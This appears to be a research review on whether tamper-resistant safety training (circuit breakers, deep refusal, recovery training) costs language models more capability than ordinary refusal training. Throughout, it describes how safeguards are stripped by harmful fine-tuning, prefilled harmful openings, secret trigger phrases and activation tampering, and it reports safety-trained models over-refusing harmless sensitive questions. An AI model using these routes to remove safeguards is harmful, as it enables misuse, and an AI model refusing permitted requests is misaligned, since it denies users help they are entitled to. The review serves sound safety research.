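# Whether tamper-resistant safety training costs a language model more capability than ordinary refusal training

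## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a very large body of text. This first stage of training is called pre-training. What the model learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and decline requests for help with harm. Refusal training, the standard way to teach a model to decline, is a comparatively short round of fine-tuning (further training) on examples of refusals or on human judgements about which answers are better.

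Refusal training usually reduces a model's general ability only slightly, and fine-tuning can easily undo it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a refusal-trained model from Meta. The model initially gave harmful answers to 1.5% of their harmful test requests. They then fine-tuned it on 100 harmful questions paired with harmful answers. That rate rose to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) had already reported that common, innocuous datasets also weaken refusal, though less.

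Researchers have since built safeguards that should be harder to remove, and some of the early ones left the model noticeably worse at ordinary work. It is an open question whether making a safeguard harder to remove necessarily reduces capability more, or whether the losses come from the particular methods people have tried. The answer matters because developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it adds little complexity and reduces capability little, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out.

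### Open weights, tampering and the alignment tax

Removal is a pressing problem mainly for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can filter the model's inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version. These safeguards don't carry over to a downloaded copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that a user can easily switch off an external filter and that no developer can recall copies already in circulation. Any remaining protection therefore has to be in the weights themselves.

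Tampering means changing a model's weights or its internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a text. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense, which covers both fine-tuning and interventions on activations that leave the weights unchanged. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives such changes when the model stays otherwise useful. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a safeguard as tamper-resistant if a chosen measure of safety stays high after a broad range of strong attackers have modified the model within a limited computing budget. An attacker might have 500 steps of fine-tuning, for example. The definition excludes anyone able to use a significant fraction of the original training compute, since that person could train a model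 without safeguards.

The definition must include the attacker's budget because an attacker with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. Resistance is therefore measured by how much work the attacker must do. Published figures for that work should be read with caution. Casper and colleagues found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while the best result in other teams' tests was around several hundred steps.

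The alignment tax is the general capability a model loses because of training meant to make it safe. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, express it as the score on a set of general tests before safety training minus the score afterwards. Suppose a model scores 65 before any safety training and 63 after refusal training, a tax of 2 points. If the same model scores 58 with a tamper-resistant safeguard, the tax is 7 points. The question is about the difference between the two taxes, which here is 5 points. For safeguards that remove knowledge, the fair comparison is with a non-resistant version of the same removal, because removing knowledge may itself reduce general capability.

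The measured tax depends on which tests are used. Most studies count only lost task accuracy, but *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) found that post-training also badly damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model can therefore show no tax on one set of tests and still have a real loss on another.

### Three meanings of "deep"

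Writers on the subject often call refusal training shallow and its replacements deep. They mean at least three different properties by this.

The depth of safety training can mean how far into an answer its effect reaches. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training changes a model's behaviour mostly over the first few tokens it writes. The Llama-2-7B base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of their test requests. When they began each of its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. A refusing opening is therefore nearly enough by itself, and training can make a model look safe just by making such openings likely. The refusal-trained chat model still continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place. Further training on examples that start harmfully and then turn to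 refusal extended refusal past the opening words and reduced that figure to 2.8%. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still break the model's refusal, although in several cases less completely than before.

Others mean the model's representations, which are the vectors of activations it computes for a piece of text at a given layer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argue that refusal training leaves the representations behind harmful answers intact, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still reach them. Their method retrains the model so that those representations point in a direction unrelated to the original one, which makes the harmful answer break down as the model writes it. It is less certain how far ordinary safety training leaves the model's internals unchanged. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds the evidence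 compatible with unchanged internals in selected models, but cautions that it does not show core reasoning circuits to be unchanged everywhere.

The remaining meaning is survival under further training, the most common form of tamper resistance. Changing a model's representations does not guarantee it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used the circuit-breaker technique to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's score on a test of that knowledge fell from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. Their best prompt-based attack raised the score only to 28%, but their best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

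A safeguard can also survive fine-tuning in a model that does not refuse. If developers filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data, the model may withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning because it never learned the material. But it has no disposition to refuse. Casper and colleagues describe one such model that answered questions about biological threats effectively when the prompt included a text containing the answer.

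The circuit-breaker result also shows that tamper resistance and jailbreak robustness are different properties. A jailbreak is a prompt crafted to get a harmful answer out of a model without changing its weights, and jailbreak robustness is a safeguard's ability to withstand such prompts. Strength against one kind of attack is poor evidence of strength against the other, and Tamirisa and colleagues exclude jailbreaks from their definition of the attacker. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined a model that Tamirisa's team had trained to withstand fine-tuning. Under the standard test format, it scored about 25% on hazardous biology, again the level of guessing. Without any attack, it scored above 45% when the evaluators put the same questions in the model's ordinary chat format and read the answer from its full reply. A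 later version closed this gap, but the same evaluators raised its score above 60% by fine-tuning it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning alone is an incomplete idea of tamper resistance, since people who run a model themselves can manipulate prompts or internal representations with far less effort.

### Two expectations about the cost

There is a plausible argument that making safety training tamper-resistant must reduce a model's capability. Ordinary refusal training can be removed in a few training steps because little else in the model depends on it. A change that is hard to undo would have to alter parts of the model that other abilities share, which should hurt those abilities. There is already some evidence of this for ordinary safety training. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the alignment tax to safety updates that overlap with the directions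 in weight space that general skills rely on, though they allow that poor data or badly calibrated refusals also contribute. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea of a safety tax to image classifiers that lost accuracy when researchers trained them against adversarial inputs. By 2024, Zou and colleagues described the trade-off between robustness and usefulness as widely accepted, before setting out to refute it. Casper and colleagues add that the methods that survive several rounds of fine-tuning have tended to reduce general knowledge and fluency. The survey includes "inevitably" in its definition of the safety tax, which is surely premature because whether the loss is inevitable is still in dispute.

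The contrary expectation is that more precise training can avoid the overlap. Sun and colleagues use a small sample of general data to estimate which directions general skills use, then remove the part of every safety update that lies along those directions. Their models balanced safety and capability better than ordinarily trained models did. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply a related projection to reinforcement learning and report no loss of accuracy on mathematics, code or instruction following. Filtering the training data gives another reason for optimism, since nothing has to be removed from a model that never learned it. But the two projection methods concern ordinary safety training. Tamper-resistant training must also stop the refusal from being undone, which makes it harder to spare other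 abilities, and the pessimistic argument is about this added requirement.

### Measuring capability and safety

Several tests recur throughout this literature. The first four measure general capability, so higher scores are better. A safe model scores low on the last three.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge, through multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects; guessing gives 25%. |
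| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning, through harder questions with up to ten options each. |
| MT-Bench | Conversation over several turns, in which the model writes full answers and another language model grades them out of 10. |
| GSM8K | School-level mathematics word problems, where only the correctness of the final answer counts. |
| WMDP | Expert knowledge close to hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, through 3,668 multiple-choice questions; guessing gives 25%. |
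| HarmBench | How often harmful requests, including ones disguised by a range of jailbreaks, draw a harmful answer. |
| StrongREJECT | How far an answer to a harmful request complies, and how specific and convincing it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. |

WMDP's questions test expert knowledge close to the dangerous kind but contain no dangerous instructions. The theory is that a model without this neighbouring knowledge lacks the dangerous knowledge too. HarmBench by itself covers only attacks through prompts, so Tamirisa and colleagues measure tamper resistance by applying its test cases after fine-tuning.

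A model that can no longer write fluently can still get a respectable score on a multiple-choice test. In the usual procedure, the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the highest as its answer. The model generates no text, so it needs only a rough preference for the right letter. A written answer takes hundreds of tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next, so a small early mistake can spoil everything after it. When Che and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR, the method from Tamirisa's team, its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 64% to 54%. That is a substantial loss, about a quarter of the model's margin over guessing, but judging by that score alone, the model would seem to still work. On MT-Bench, which scores written answers, the same model fell from 7.8 to 1.2 out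 of 10, and when the researchers read its output, they found that it struggled with basic fluency.

The same limitation affects tests of whether a model has forgotten something. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) describes a WMDP question on which two unlearning methods each moved the model's choice from the correct B to D. The usual scoring counted both methods as successful, but each model produced malformed text when asked to answer the question in its own words.

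A drop in multiple-choice scores is still a useful warning. When tampering cut a model's MMLU-Pro score by a tenth or more, Hossain and colleagues found that scores for conversation, instruction following, mathematics and coding fell by at least as much in 79–89% of cases. But their figure covers only models whose MMLU-Pro score dropped, so it leaves out the troublesome case, in which a model's writing fails while its multiple-choice score holds steady.

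Tamper resistance is trivial to achieve if capability doesn't matter. Tamirisa and colleagues give the extreme example of overwriting a model's weights with random noise. The resulting model scores at chance on WMDP, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning will not change that, because there is nothing left to recover. An attacker would have to train a new model from the beginning, but the noised model is also useless as a language model. Any method that damages a model badly enough will gain some resistance in the same way, so a resistance score can't be interpreted without a capability score for the same model.

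One remedy is to combine the two in a single metric, as Che and colleagues do for knowledge-removal methods. They take the drop in WMDP score, subtract the drop in general capability, and divide by the drop in WMDP score that would bring the original model down to guessing. MT-Bench makes up half of the capability measure because it is the only one of their tests that captures fluency. A flawless removal scores 1 and an untouched model scores 0. The noise-filled model would also score about 0, because its loss of general capability would roughly cancel its drop in WMDP score.

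Comparisons of attacks also need to account for lost capability. When Hossain and colleagues used fine-tuning to raise StrongREJECT scores as far as possible, one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. It complied with harmful requests but was probably no longer capable enough to help much with them. Their main comparison therefore includes only attacks that lower the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth.

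## What ordinary refusal training costs, and what it costs to extend refusal past the first words

The extra capability loss from a tamper-resistant safeguard is the total loss it causes minus the loss from ordinary refusal training. Researchers have measured the loss from ordinary training at anything from nearly nothing to two-thirds of a model's reasoning score, and much of the variation comes from how they did the training.

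### InstructGPT and the first repairs

OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), is an early case with detailed figures. OpenAI started from GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model trained only to continue text, fine-tuned it on answers that people had written, and then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a separate reward model learned to predict which of several answers people would prefer, and GPT-3 learned to write answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the final model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but plain RLHF lowered scores on several standard tests.

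| Test | GPT-3 | Plain RLHF | RLHF with pre-training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about figures in a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Higher scores are better, and each prompt included a few worked examples. The last column shows the results when the team also updated the model on ordinary pre-training text at every step of reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the lost performance. It roughly doubled the training time of this stage, though the stage still used less than 2% of the computing needed to pre-train GPT-3.

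Ouyang and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, which was to strengthen the penalty RLHF normally includes for drifting away from the starting model. On a smaller version of the model, even 100 times the usual penalty did not fully restore the lost scores. What the model was trained on mattered more than the strength of the penalty.

When the prompt contained no worked examples, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 under plain RLHF, and mixing in pre-training text raised it only to 15.2. InstructGPT is a rough guide to how much refusal training reduces capability, because its training data prioritized helpfulness. The finished model gave advice when the team asked it how to steal from a grocery store.

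Lin and colleagues later studied the alignment tax more broadly, in work that *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* summarises. They also found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Model merging, which combines the weights of different models, worked best of the remedies they tried, but a slight loss remained.

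### Refusal training on reasoning models

Refusal training can do far more damage to a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on s1.1-32B, a Qwen chat model that other researchers had trained on worked examples of reasoning. That training had raised the model's average score on three mathematics and science tests from 40.8% to 63.4%. It had also weakened the model's refusals, and the share of harmful questions that drew a harmful answer rose from 16.7% to 60.4%.

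The team then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 safety examples, with five passes over the data, and compared two sources of examples. DirectRefusal, which the team created, pairs every harmful question with the same one-line thought that the model should not answer, followed by a refusal. SafeChain's examples reason about the request at length before declining. DirectRefusal reduced harmful answers to 0.8%, but the average reasoning score fell by 30.9 points to 32.5%. That is below the score of the chat model that s1.1-32B came from, so the safety training more than cancelled the benefit of the reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by 7.1 points and left harmful answers at 30.8%.

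Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their results on two other models make this less convincing. On LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 49.5% to 41.4% without reducing harmful answers, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%. On a DeepSeek model of the same size, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by just one point and reduced harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain's text came from a larger DeepSeek model, and the team conjectured that safety examples do less damage when they resemble what the model would write itself.

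Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller model of the same family. They had the model restate each chain of thought and each answer from three sets of safety examples in its own words. Where a restatement was too long or commented on the task, they kept the original. They trained one copy of the model on the original text and another on the restated text, with the same requests and settings. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and answered safely 38.3% of the time.

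| Safety examples | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, restated text | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, restated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

With DirectRefusal, restating the examples prevented 30 of the 39 points of loss caused by the original text, and the model still refused almost as reliably. Learning to refuse therefore can't account for most of that loss. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusal, which suggests that much of the training in these experiments was unnecessary for safety.

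The remaining losses of 9 to 16 points are large, though their exact size is uncertain. The untouched reasoning model scored only 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the score of an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size. The evaluators allowed 5,000 tokens for thinking and answer together, so some of the failures may be unfinished answers. *ThinkSafe* (2026) offers some support for the general point. It steers a model towards refusal, has the model write its own safety examples, and reports a better balance of safety and reasoning on Qwen3 and DeepSeek models.

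All of these experiments used fixed examples, and Huang and colleagues left open whether reinforcement learning would cause the same damage. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to safety and reasoning problems together. It removes the part of a safety update that would worsen reasoning, using a projection much like Niu and colleagues'. The paper reports better safety with no loss of general reasoning on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

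The guarantee behind this is approximate, since it holds only for small steps and for the kinds of reasoning in the training data. *SAVeR²* also measures the tax as the drop from the model's score before training, but the training includes practice at reasoning. A model could therefore match its old score and still score lower than it would have after the same practice without safety training.

Refusal training therefore reduces capability little when developers do it carefully, but it can reduce it a lot when they don't, so later comparisons depend on which refusal training is the baseline. Suppose a tamper-resistant safeguard lowered s1.1-32B's score by 20 points. The model would score 11 points higher than with DirectRefusal, but 20 points lower than with a careful recipe that caused no loss. The careful recipe is the fairer baseline, because a developer choosing between safeguards would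 use the best refusal training available. Many studies avoid the problem by starting from a released chat model, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its score already reflects any loss from refusal training, so any further drop is the extra loss.

### How refusal comes to depend on the opening words

Qi and colleagues found a weakness in ordinary refusal training, which mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to their harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To see how far the training's effect reached, they fed harmful answers to 330 requests, token by token, to the chat model and its base model. At each position they calculated the KL divergence between the two, a measure of how much their next-token predictions differ. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that, so once a harmful answer was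 under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

A little probability shows why training can stop there. The probability that a model gives a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is a product:

P(*h* | *x*) = P(first token of *h* | *x*) × P(rest of *h* | *x*, first token of *h*)

If training pushes the first token's probability to zero, the whole product is zero, even if the model would certainly complete the answer once someone supplied that token. Nothing in ordinary training discourages this shortcut. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what would follow.

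The same pattern helps explain why a few fine-tuning steps can undo refusal. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on harmful answers, the opening tokens had the largest error and caused the largest changes to the weights. The model's predictions also changed most at those tokens, which is where its refusal lay.

The weakness persists in models newer than Llama-2. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) covers 32 open models and eight commercial ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its tests on the commercial models identified a safety risk in services that let the user write the beginning of the model's response.

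### Training a model to recover from a harmful start

Qi and colleagues extended refusal past the first words by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on what they call safety recovery examples. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they placed the refusal right after the request. Otherwise, they placed it after the start of the harmful answer, which they cut off after a random number of tokens, up to 100, even in the middle of a sentence. Each training batch also contained four times as many harmless instructions, with answers written by the original model, to change its ordinary behaviour as little as possible.

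They repeated the training with shorter harmful openings. The table shows how often each model continued harmfully when given the first 5, 40 or 160 tokens of a harmful answer. AlpacaEval measures general usefulness as the percentage of a model's answers that a judge prefers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Longest harmful opening in training | Harmful after 5 tokens | Harmful after 40 tokens | Harmful after 160 tokens | AlpacaEval |
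|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no recovery training | 42.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% | 51.8 |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 41.8% | 40.0% | 50.9 |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% | 22.7% | 50.7 |
| 50 tokens | 1.5% | 8.5% | 14.8% | 50.1 |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 4.5% | 6.7% | 49.5 |

Models trained on longer harmful openings could still refuse further into an answer. A model trained on openings of up to 5 tokens nearly always resisted a 5-token opening, but it continued harmfully after a 40-token one in 41.8% of cases, compared with 57.0% for the original model. Training on openings of up to 100 tokens also helped against 160-token openings. The training reduced harmful answers under other kinds of attack too, from 36.5% to 18.4% when attackers appended an optimised string of characters to the request, and from 54.9% to 11.3% when they tried many sampling settings and kept the worst answer.

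Capability fell only slightly. The deepest version scored 2.3 points lower on AlpacaEval, while scores on MMLU, GSM8K and two other tests of mathematics and programming each changed by less than half a point.

This experiment comes closest to changing only the depth of refusal. The four retrained models had the same starting point, harmful requests, refusals and harmless data, and differed only in the length of the harmful openings. The deepest model scored 1.4 points lower on AlpacaEval than the shallowest, which is the best estimate here of how much capability is lost to depth itself. The loss is small but probably real, since it is roughly four times the variation of 0.3 to 0.4 points between repeated measurements. The 2.3-point drop from the original model is harder to interpret because the original received no further training, and another round of ordinary refusal training might also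 have lowered its score.

The experiment is weaker evidence about stronger models. Llama-2-7B-Chat solved only 25.5% of GSM8K's school-level problems and 3.6% of a harder set, so a loss of mathematical ability like the one Huang and colleagues found in a reasoning model could hardly have shown up. The harmless instructions probably also limited any loss, much as pre-training text did for InstructGPT. And Qi and colleagues deepened the refusals of a finished chat model, because without Meta's training data they could not build deep refusal in from the start.

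### Deeper refusal under fine-tuning

Recovery training protected the model much better against accidents than against attackers. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original model and the recovery-trained one on the same data, then measured how often each gave harmful answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Original model | Deepened model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of conversations (harmless) | 23.4% | 2.1% |
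| Database queries (harmless) | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| 100 harmful questions with harmful answers | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Examples of an absolutely obedient persona | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Harmful answers tied to a secret trigger phrase | 90.9% | 80.0% |

The last row shows harmful answers when the request contained the trigger. Even the deepened model's modest advantage depended on the attacker's settings. When the attack began with smaller steps, the deepened model gave harmful answers slightly more often than the original, at 83.6% against 80.5%. An attacker with 100 examples can still get harmful answers more than half the time. The small capability loss from recovery training therefore mainly reflects what jailbreak robustness requires, and can't be used to estimate the loss from tamper resistance.

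Qi and colleagues also tried to protect refusal during fine-tuning by adding a penalty that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original and constrained later tokens very little. With this penalty, a model fine-tuned on the 100 harmful examples gave harmful answers only 4.6% of the time. The model could still learn most harmless tasks about as well as before, though it scored 37.4% after training on GSM8K, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Applying the strong penalty to every token reduced harmful answers to 0.5%, but it also lowered the GSM8K score to 2.1%, from 25.5% before any fine-tuning.

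That is encouraging for precise methods in general, but the penalty doesn't protect open-weight models, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune without it.

Later work has extended refusal past the opening words in other ways. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model in stages on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Averaged over three models, the staged training suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training on such pairs. This makes it harder to bypass refusal by supplying the start of an answer, but the effect was measured without altering the trained model's weights, so it doesn't show how well the deeper refusal would survive fine-tuning.

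*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged. While the model is writing, the method inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reads the model's internal activations there. These activations separate harmful from harmless text much more clearly than those at the surrounding words, and the separation improves as the answer gets longer. Evidently, the activations of refusal-trained models still distinguish harmful text deep into an answer, even when the models continue writing it. Because the weights are unchanged, a check of this kind need not reduce capability, but anyone running a downloaded copy can switch it off.

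## Circuit breakers and other methods that alter harmful representations

Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breaking in June 2024 to make a harmful answer break down into nonsense while the model is writing it. The method changes the model's weights, so it comes with every downloaded copy, unlike a separate check on the activations.

People can disguise a harmful request in countless ways, and adversarial training, which fine-tunes a model on known attacks, often fails against attacks its developers didn't anticipate. But a harmful answer needs much the same internal representations whichever prompt led to it, so training that disrupts those representations should also protect against new disguises.

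### How representation rerouting works

Zou and colleagues' main technique, representation rerouting, uses two collections of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which the team generated with an uncensored language model. The retain set contains text that the model being trained should continue to process as before, such as ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous.

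When a model that already refuses well, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reads a plain harmful request, its activations mostly lead towards a refusal, so disrupting them would damage its ability to refuse. The team therefore included harmful answers with the requests removed, which bypasses the refusal and exposes the representations they wanted to disrupt. This reduced average attack success from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also added examples of refusals to the retain set to preserve the model's existing ability to refuse.

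Training involves two versions of the model. One is the original, whose weights stay frozen. The other is a copy with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of additional weights and the only ones that change. Each training step has four parts:

1. The two models both read a batch of harmful text and a batch of retained text.
2. For the harmful text, the rerouting loss compares the original's representation *h* with the copy's representation *h′*. The loss is ReLU(cos(*h*, *h′*)). The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so training stops pushing once the vectors are at right angles.
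3. For the retained text, the retain loss is the L2 distance ‖*h* − *h′*‖₂, the straight-line distance between the two vectors. It is zero only if the copy's representation hasn't changed.
4. The adapters are adjusted to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses.

The weights in that sum change during training. At step *t* of *T*, the rerouting loss has weight α(1 − *t*/2*T*) and the retain loss has weight α*t*/2*T*, where α is a constant. Almost all the weight is on the rerouting loss at the start, but the two weights are equal at α/2 by the last step, so the later steps do more to preserve ordinary behaviour. For the two language models in the main experiments, training took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

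The team applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. When they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a copy trained with this loss the opening of a harmful answer, the copy's activations began to diverge sharply from the original's at layer 10, before the copy had written anything. When they gave a Mistral model a slightly disguised opening, the activations diverged only after the model had started writing.

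### The effect on capability

Zou and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2. In the table, the Open LLM score is the average of six tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU and GSM8K. Attack success is the average over plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack.

| Model | MT-Bench | Open LLM | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, original | 8.05 | 68.8 | 38.1% |
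| Llama-3, rerouted | 8.00 | 68.3 | 3.8% |
| Mistral, original | 7.60 | 65.4 | 76.7% |
| Mistral, rerouted | 7.53 | 65.4 | 9.8% |
| Mistral, adversarially trained (R2D2) | 6.00 | 61.2 | 31.7% |
| Cygnet | 8.21 | 71.9 | 0.8% |

The Llama-3 model already had refusal training, so these small drops reflect the capability lost by adding rerouting. The MT-Bench result is more reassuring than the Open LLM average because it comes from written answers. The largest loss among the six tests in that average was 1.8 points on HellaSwag, while GSM8K fell only from 78.6% to 78.5%.

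The method also worked on a model that reads images. It reduced compliance with harmful requests under an image-based attack from 91.0% to 14.3%, while the model's score on a test of understanding images and text together fell by half a point. On a Llama-3 agent that could call software functions, it reduced compliance with harmful requests from 82% to 14% when the evaluators forced the agent to begin a call. The agent's score on ordinary function calling rose from 74.8 to 76.0.

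The comparison with R2D2 may overstate how much capability adversarial training removes. Unlike the other Mistral models, R2D2 started from a version of Mistral that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Its Open LLM average is 4.2 points below that of the original Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2, but most of the gap comes from one test, TruthfulQA, on which it scored 45.5% against 66.8%. On MMLU it scored 2.2 points higher. An unknown part of these differences must come from the starting models.

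Cygnet's results need similar caution. Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling representations, scored higher than the original model on both capability measures. This shows that a very robust model can also be capable, but not that circuit breakers improve capability, since there is no version of Cygnet with the same additional training and no circuit breakers.

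The team did find a trade-off between robustness and capability when they varied the training recipe. When they left refusals out of Llama-3's retain set, average attack success fell from 2.5% to 0.6%, but the MT-Bench score also fell. On Mistral, they replaced the cosine loss with the loss from RMU, an unlearning method that pushes representations towards a fixed random vector. Attack success fell from 7.0% to 2.8%, and MT-Bench from 7.5 to 7.1. Rerouting caused little capability loss partly because its developers chose settings that gave up some robustness to preserve capability.

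### Refusals of harmless requests

General capability tests can miss another kind of loss, the refusal of harmless requests. Zou and colleagues measured this with 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Rerouting raised the refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral. R2D2 refused 10.6% of the requests, and Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6%. The increase for Llama-3, about 20 more refusals in 500 requests, is modest but not negligible for users.

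The increase is much larger for harmless questions on sensitive topics. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared circuit breaking with further refusal training on three chat models, using harmful multi-turn conversations. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. OR-Bench and PHTest measure refusals of harmless requests, so lower is better. HumanEval measures programming ability.

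| Version | Attack success | OR-Bench refusals | PHTest refusals | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% | 8.0% | 13.7% | 68.3% | 79.1% | 59.2% |
| Further refusal training | 19.5% | 22.0% | 57.3% | 68.2% | 76.2% | 54.3% |
| Circuit breaking | 16.5% | 36.0% | 52.0% | 67.7% | 78.5% | 59.8% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 8.0% | 28.7% | 67.9% | 78.7% | 59.8% |

Circuit breaking preserved mathematical and programming ability better than refusal training did, at about the same level of robustness. The same was true of the Qwen and Mistral models in the study. However, refusal training lowered programming scores by nearly five points, which suggests that it was not the most careful refusal training available.

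Both methods made the model far more likely to refuse harmless questions, such as how methamphetamine harms the body. Lu and colleagues found that the model's representations of such borderline questions overlapped with those of harmful ones, so training that disrupted one also disrupted the other. Zou and colleagues saw a much smaller increase in refusals on WildChat, possibly because it contains mostly ordinary requests.

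X-Boundary reduces over-refusal by training the model to distinguish borderline questions from harmful ones. Lu and colleagues added borderline questions with helpful answers to the retain set. They also added a loss that pushes the representations of refusals, where most of the disrupted harmful text ends up, to right angles with those of borderline questions. These changes returned OR-Bench refusals to their original level and removed about 60% of the increase on PHTest, with no loss of robustness to the attack in the table. Much of the over-refusal therefore came from imprecise training.

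Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, identify a related gap in the original method, whose rerouting loss moves harmful representations away from their original positions but does not keep them away from harmless ones. Their replacement loss separates the two groups and draws the harmful representations together. On Llama 3 8B, it reduced the success rate of attacks on the model's input embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token, from 29% to 5%, and they report no loss of general capability. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) also builds on circuit breaking and reports up to 95% fewer successful attacks with little effect on capability, though Simko and colleagues found its training hard to keep stable.

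### Rerouting after fine-tuning

Most of this protection is available without changing the weights. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier, or probe, to read Llama-3's activations and stop the answer when it detected harmful content. They set it to refuse as many WildChat requests as the rerouted model did. Averaged over five tests, attack success was 32.6% for the original model, 6.8% with the probe and 3.1% with rerouting. The attackers did not know about the probe, so the 6.8% figure may understate how often informed attackers would succeed.

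How useful it is to build protection into the weights depends on how well it survives changes to them, and the evidence is unfavorable. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned several protected models on harmful data and then measured how often HarmBench requests succeeded. Averaged over five fine-tuning attacks, the requests succeeded 72.5% of the time on the refusal-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 84.8% of the time on the same model with rerouting.

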